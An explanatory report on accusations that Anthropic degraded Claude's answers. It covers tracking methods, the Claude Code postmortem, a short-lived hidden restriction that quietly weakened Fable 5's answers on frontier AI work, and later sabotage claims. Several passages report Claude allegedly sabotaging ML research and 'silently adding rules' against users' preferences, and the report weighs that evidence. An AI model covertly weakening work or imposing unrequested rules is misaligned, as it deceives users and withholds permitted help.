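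One of the most sensitive methods uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Some providers return them on request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to a model every hour and asked for one token in reply. Log probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers averaged them over 24 requests, compared that average with the average for the next 24, and flagged only very large shifts. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. It would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices.

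The researchers tracked 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new chips or software, so the researchers could not determine the cause of a change without the provider's help. Anthropic was not among the ten providers they tracked.

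*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that needs only the text of answers from the service being checked. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest changes in settings, such as a higher temperature, shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain odd at any temperature. The evaluation covered 143,955 responses, and its honest endpoints served two models whose weights anyone can download. Applying the test to Claude is difficult because it requires the genuine model's probabilities, and only Anthropic and its partners can run Claude.

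Outsiders can still repeat the same tasks with Claude and track its score. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) showed how to get more information from such tests. Their method counts only the questions where either the old or new version succeeded and the other failed. If performance hasn't changed, each version should succeed on about half of them.

In an invented example, a model answers about half of 1,000 questions correctly. On a second run, 62 right answers become wrong and 38 wrong ones become right, so the score drops by 2.4 points. A tester who compares only the two totals would expect a drop that large by chance about 14% of the time, but one who compares question by question would expect a split at least as lopsided as 62 to 38 only about 1% of the time. With enough questions, Kübler and colleagues could confirm drops as small as 0.3%.

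The September postmortem prompted MarginLab to set up a public tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks every day, according to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the score must move by about 13.8 points to count as a significant change over one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points over a week's 350, and 2.3 points over four weeks' 1,400. A real drop of 3 points would therefore take between one and four weeks to show, and the worst misrouting of 2025 ended sooner than that. The tracker's maker admitted on Hacker News that the daily results were "not super useful at the moment" and that larger samples were expensive.

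Even so, the tracker has been useful. In a Hacker News discussion of its results in January 2026, a member of the Claude Code team confirmed that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness, the software around the model, on 26 January and removed it two days later. A co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier programming benchmark, warned there that much of the variation in the scores could be chance, and mentioned overloaded servers as one source. Another commenter replied that such a tracker should catch drops caused by overloaded servers.

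Another public tracker, AI Stupid Level's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), tests coding, reasoning and tool use separately. It adds up small deviations over time, so a slow decline eventually sets off an alarm. On 8 November 2026 it showed no sustained decline for Sonnet 4.6, but it had only 25 to 46 days of history on its current tests, too little to rule out an earlier decline.

A fall in the score would look much the same whether Anthropic had introduced a bug, misjudged an optimization or deliberately switched to a cheaper model. The most informative test would be to run identical tasks at busy and quiet hours for several weeks. A steady gap would show that quality depends on load, which most readers would take Anthropic's denial to rule out. But a bug tied to batch size could produce the same gap. Establishing intent would require evidence from inside the company, such as deployment records,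 internal messages or staff testimony.

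## Whether the denial has held in 2026

Twice in 2026, Anthropic's own documents described decisions that made some of Claude's answers worse. Whether those decisions contradict Anthropic's denial depends partly on the denial's wording, which the company has changed twice.

| Date | Anthropic's wording | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2025 | It never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors" | Deliberate reductions for any reason | Accidents |
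| 17 September 2025 | It never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" | Reductions for those three reasons | Reductions for other reasons, such as speed or safety |
| 23 April 2026 | "We never intentionally degrade our models" | Deliberate weakening of the models for any reason | Accidents, and changes to the product around the model |

The second wording omits "intentionally", so a bug that occurred only when servers were busy would arguably violate it. The third applies whatever the motive, but it refers to "our models" rather than quality. If Claude Code gives a worse answer because of a lower effort setting, Anthropic can still say that it did not degrade the model.

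### Three changes to Claude Code

The third wording comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This postmortem covers six weeks of complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic traced the problems to three changes in Claude Code that also affected Cowork and a kit for building agents, but not the API.

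The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and it used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks" (latency is waiting time). Users could switch back, but most stayed on the default. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April and called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff".

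The second, on 26 March, involved the reasoning that Claude keeps in the conversation history so that it can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic caches text it has already processed to make repeated requests cheaper, but drops that text after a period of inactivity. A session idle for more than an hour would have to be processed again anyway, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning at that point to reduce the amount of text to process. It meant to do this once per idle period, but a bug made the software do it on every later turn.

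Suppose a programmer comes back from a long lunch and sends ten more messages. Under the intended design, Claude would lose its reasoning from the morning but keep its reasoning from after lunch, so at the tenth message it could still see why it had made an edit at the second. With the bug, it could see only its most recent block of reasoning. Users said Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The bug also made the cache useless for these sessions, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

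The bug got past human and AI code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. Afterwards it ran its review tool on the faulty code again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

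The third change was an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so when Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

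Of these three changes, only the lower effort setting was a knowing reduction in quality. Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly worse results, and it went ahead because the answers came faster. The length limit was also a decision rather than a bug, but Anthropic had tested it and found no harm. In judging the denial, what Anthropic expected matters more than whether it made a change deliberately, because almost every software update is deliberate, including the caching change that ended up with a bug.

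It contradicts the first wording if "quality" means what people get by default, since "other factors" would include speed. It contradicts the second only if Anthropic's real reason was demand. It doesn't contradict the third, read literally, because the weights were the same and high effort was still available.

### Laurenzo's logs and Cherny's reply

The best-known complaint before the postmortem came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who analyzed logs of Claude Code sessions. *17,871 Thinking Blocks Later* (gu-log, 2026) reports that the sample included 17,871 blocks of Claude's thinking. Laurenzo found that from late February Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once. It also made more mistakes, stopped too early and asked for unnecessary permission. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026)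 quoted the conclusion that Claude had become "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

Laurenzo linked the decline to a drop in how much Claude thought, estimated in the analysis at about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on GitHub and on Hacker News (as bcherny), praising the analysis but disputing the diagnosis. A February update had hidden Claude's thinking from the screen and from the logs stored on users' computers, so an analysis of those logs would find less thinking even if Claude was thinking as much as before.

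Cherny did name two changes that could have reduced the thinking itself. On 9 February, Anthropic made "adaptive thinking" the default, letting the model decide how long to think. The other was the change to medium effort, which Cherny dated to 3 March, a day before the date given in the postmortem.

Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a drop in February, and Anthropic did not mention it in the postmortem, so part of Laurenzo's finding may still be unexplained. Hidden thinking could distort a measure of how much Claude thinks, but it should not affect a count of the files Claude opens before an edit. However, the logs came from one demanding user's projects, and a change in that user's work in late February could have produced a similar shift.

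Other complaints fit the postmortem better. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft whom Nolan quoted, had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude "extremely sloppy" for two weeks. The lower default effort level can't explain that, but the caching bug might.

### Notice and motive

Nolan wrote that Anthropic had made the effort change "quietly", and many users agreed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the change was in the changelog. Cherny added that Claude Code had announced it in a pop-up that let users opt out, and had shown the effort level the first few times people opened the program. On 6 March Cherny also posted on X that users could choose low effort for speed or high effort for "more intelligence" (Axios, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

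Anthropic did disclose the effort change, though not everyone noticed. One programmer replied to Cherny's post on Hacker News that they learned of the change only when output quality "nosedived", and that they lost about a day of work. Subscribers who used Cowork or the desktop app on the Pro plan had a stronger complaint, since Nolan reported in mid-April that they couldn't change the default.

The charge of secrecy is stronger for the other two changes. Anthropic does not mention notifying users of either in the postmortem. It does not publish Claude Code's system prompt, so users could not look up the length limit. They were also unlikely to measure its effect, because MarginLab's tracker takes at least a week to confirm a drop of three points, and Anthropic withdrew the limit after four days.

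Many users suspected that Anthropic's real reason for lowering effort was a shortage of computing power. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suffered a series of outages and tightened usage limits at peak hours. Anthropic denied to Axios that the changes had anything to do with limited computing power or with Mythos, the larger model it had just announced.

Anthropic's stated reasons are plausible, and the lower default applied at all hours, unlike throttling at busy times. But Cherny called medium effort a "sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve", so cost was at least part of the calculation. Less thinking made subscribers' usage limits last longer and also saved Anthropic computing power, and an outsider can't tell how much each influenced the decision.

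On 23 April Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers. This helped people whose limits the caching bug had used up, but did little for anyone who had lost a day to bad code. Anthropic also promised to test every change to Claude Code's prompt on a broad set of evaluations, to gradually introduce any changes that might reduce intelligence, and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers.

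### The hidden restriction in Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card. In one paragraph, which a commenter copied into the Hacker News discussion of the card, Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as the design of AI chips or the software that trains a model across many machines. When a classifier detected such a request, Anthropic would interfere with the request or the model to make the answer less useful. The user would get an answer with no sign that it was weaker than usual.

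With Fable 5's other new safeguards, such as the one for biology, users saw a notice when a less capable model took over.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. As with the 2025 routing error, a problem that affects few requests overall can still affect much of some people's work. An engineer who builds training software, for example, might have run into the restriction every day.

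Anthropic's main reason was safety. It worried about speeding up AI development overall, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", a phrase it repeated in the corrected version of its *System Card* (2026). It admitted it was unsure how severe these risks were. It also noted that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and argued that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to break those terms.

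These are reasons for a restriction, but not for hiding it. The likely reason for hiding it is that people who see a refusal know the classifier has flagged their request and can rephrase it until it gets through, while a weak answer might not alert them.

The objections began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in "an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety has been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. thezvi also read the restriction as aimed at Anthropic's rivals in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos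 5*.

A visible restriction would have answered Lambert's complaint about the manner of the restriction, but not Howard's. Howard's complaint was about who may use the model for what, so it applies equally to an open refusal.

On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic had used the same phrase in April about the effort setting, and both times it was describing a choice rather than an accident.

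Under the new rule, when a request in the apps triggers the classifier, Anthropic sends it to the latest Opus model and shows the user which model that is. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has chosen to use a fallback. Anthropic replaced the original description in the system card with a corrected one on 11 June.

In the corrected card, Anthropic still describes the hidden version, calling it "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with apparent distress. The launched version did not increase this apparent distress.

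This case is much harder to reconcile with the denial than the effort setting was. Anthropic deliberately modified the model's capabilities to make some answers worse, so the third wording, only seven weeks old, was untrue while the restriction was in force. The first wording was untrue too, because it also rules out "other factors". The second is still true, because Anthropic acted for reasons other than demand, time of day or server load.

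### A published policy that users could not see

Anthropic could fairly reply that it had disclosed that the restriction existed. Institutions often publish a rule without revealing when they apply it. A tax office, for example, may announce that it audits some returns without saying in advance whose. Publication also had an effect, because critics found the paragraph on the first day and Anthropic gave way on the second. The restriction affected so few requests that outsiders might never have found it with their own tests if the company had left it out of the card.

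But a taxpayer eventually learns of an audit, and someone who got a weakened answer from Fable 5 might never have learned of it. They could have spent days on a bad design, or concluded that their own idea did not work. Classifiers also make mistakes. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, described Fable 5's safeguards in general as "a little too trigger-happy". Users can complain or go elsewhere when a safeguard interferes with a legitimate request, but only if they know it happened.

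The system card therefore counts as disclosure of the policy, but not of its use in any particular conversation. It gave critics enough information to oppose the restriction, but even a user who had read all 319 pages would have had almost no way to tell whether the restriction was behind a suspicious answer.

### The sabotage claims of November

The restriction lasted two days but has hurt Anthropic's credibility for much longer. On 24 November the developer Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine learning research. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), the post got nearly three million views. Another developer, Astropulse, compared two image models trained on the same artwork, one built with Claude and trained for 24,000 steps, and the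 other built with Google's Gemini Neon and trained for only 4,000. Astropulse later reported that removing Claude's changes from other projects made the software run 1.6 times faster.

Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied to Schirano that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". For Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, Arbus said Anthropic had instead limited some research skills during training, so that the model was about as capable in those areas as Opus 5.5. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) quoted one example, "kernel work", which is writing the low-level code that runs on AI chips. In a later post, Arbus wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and admitted that the hidden limits of June had been a mistake.

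The qualification "at serving time" matters because Anthropic still makes a model worse at some AI research than it could be, but now does so in the weights. This is fairer to users, since everyone gets the same model and a benchmark can measure its weaknesses. It also makes the third wording harder to interpret, because a model that never had a skill has arguably not been degraded, even though Anthropic withheld the skill on purpose.

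The evidence of sabotage is weak. Ordinary mistakes can also produce slow or clumsy code, and Astropulse compared two separately built programs. Some accusers relied on confessions they had extracted from Claude, which prove nothing, as Drew Breunig objected. 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026) reported that when Xinya Du corrected an experiment that seemed to show sabotage, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 7%.

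Arbus attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", meaning that Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, complained that Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore users' skin-tone preferences. If that is accurate, Claude disobeyed its instructions and hid it, but that would not show that anyone at Anthropic intended it. Arbus also noted that screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card were circulating again. Because Anthropic has secretly weakened answers before, though only for two days, some users now think mistakes are deliberate when they might once have put them down to chance.

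### The alleged A/B test

In August 2026, Anthropic was also accused of A/B testing lower reasoning effort on Claude Code users. This has not been established.

Anthropic runs comparisons of this general kind. The Fable 5 system card describes A/B tests before a model's release, from which Anthropic analyzed 40,000 conversations per model on Claude Code and another 40,000 per model on claude.ai. Cherny announced in April that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for business customers, and Anthropic promised gradual rollouts in the postmortem. So two people could get different effort levels for reasons that Anthropic had more or less announced.

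Like the March change, a secret test of lower effort would not contradict the third wording, since the model would be the same. But it would differ from that change because users got a notice in March and could opt out. Cherny also wrote that Anthropic tries to "avoid changing settings on users' behalf".

Users could check part of the allegation. Claude Code sends the effort level to Anthropic's servers with each request, and a technically skilled user can intercept that traffic. If two copies of the same version, with the same settings and the same kind of subscription, sent different values, Anthropic would be treating those users differently. This check would not detect a change in effort made on Anthropic's servers, because the requests would look identical.
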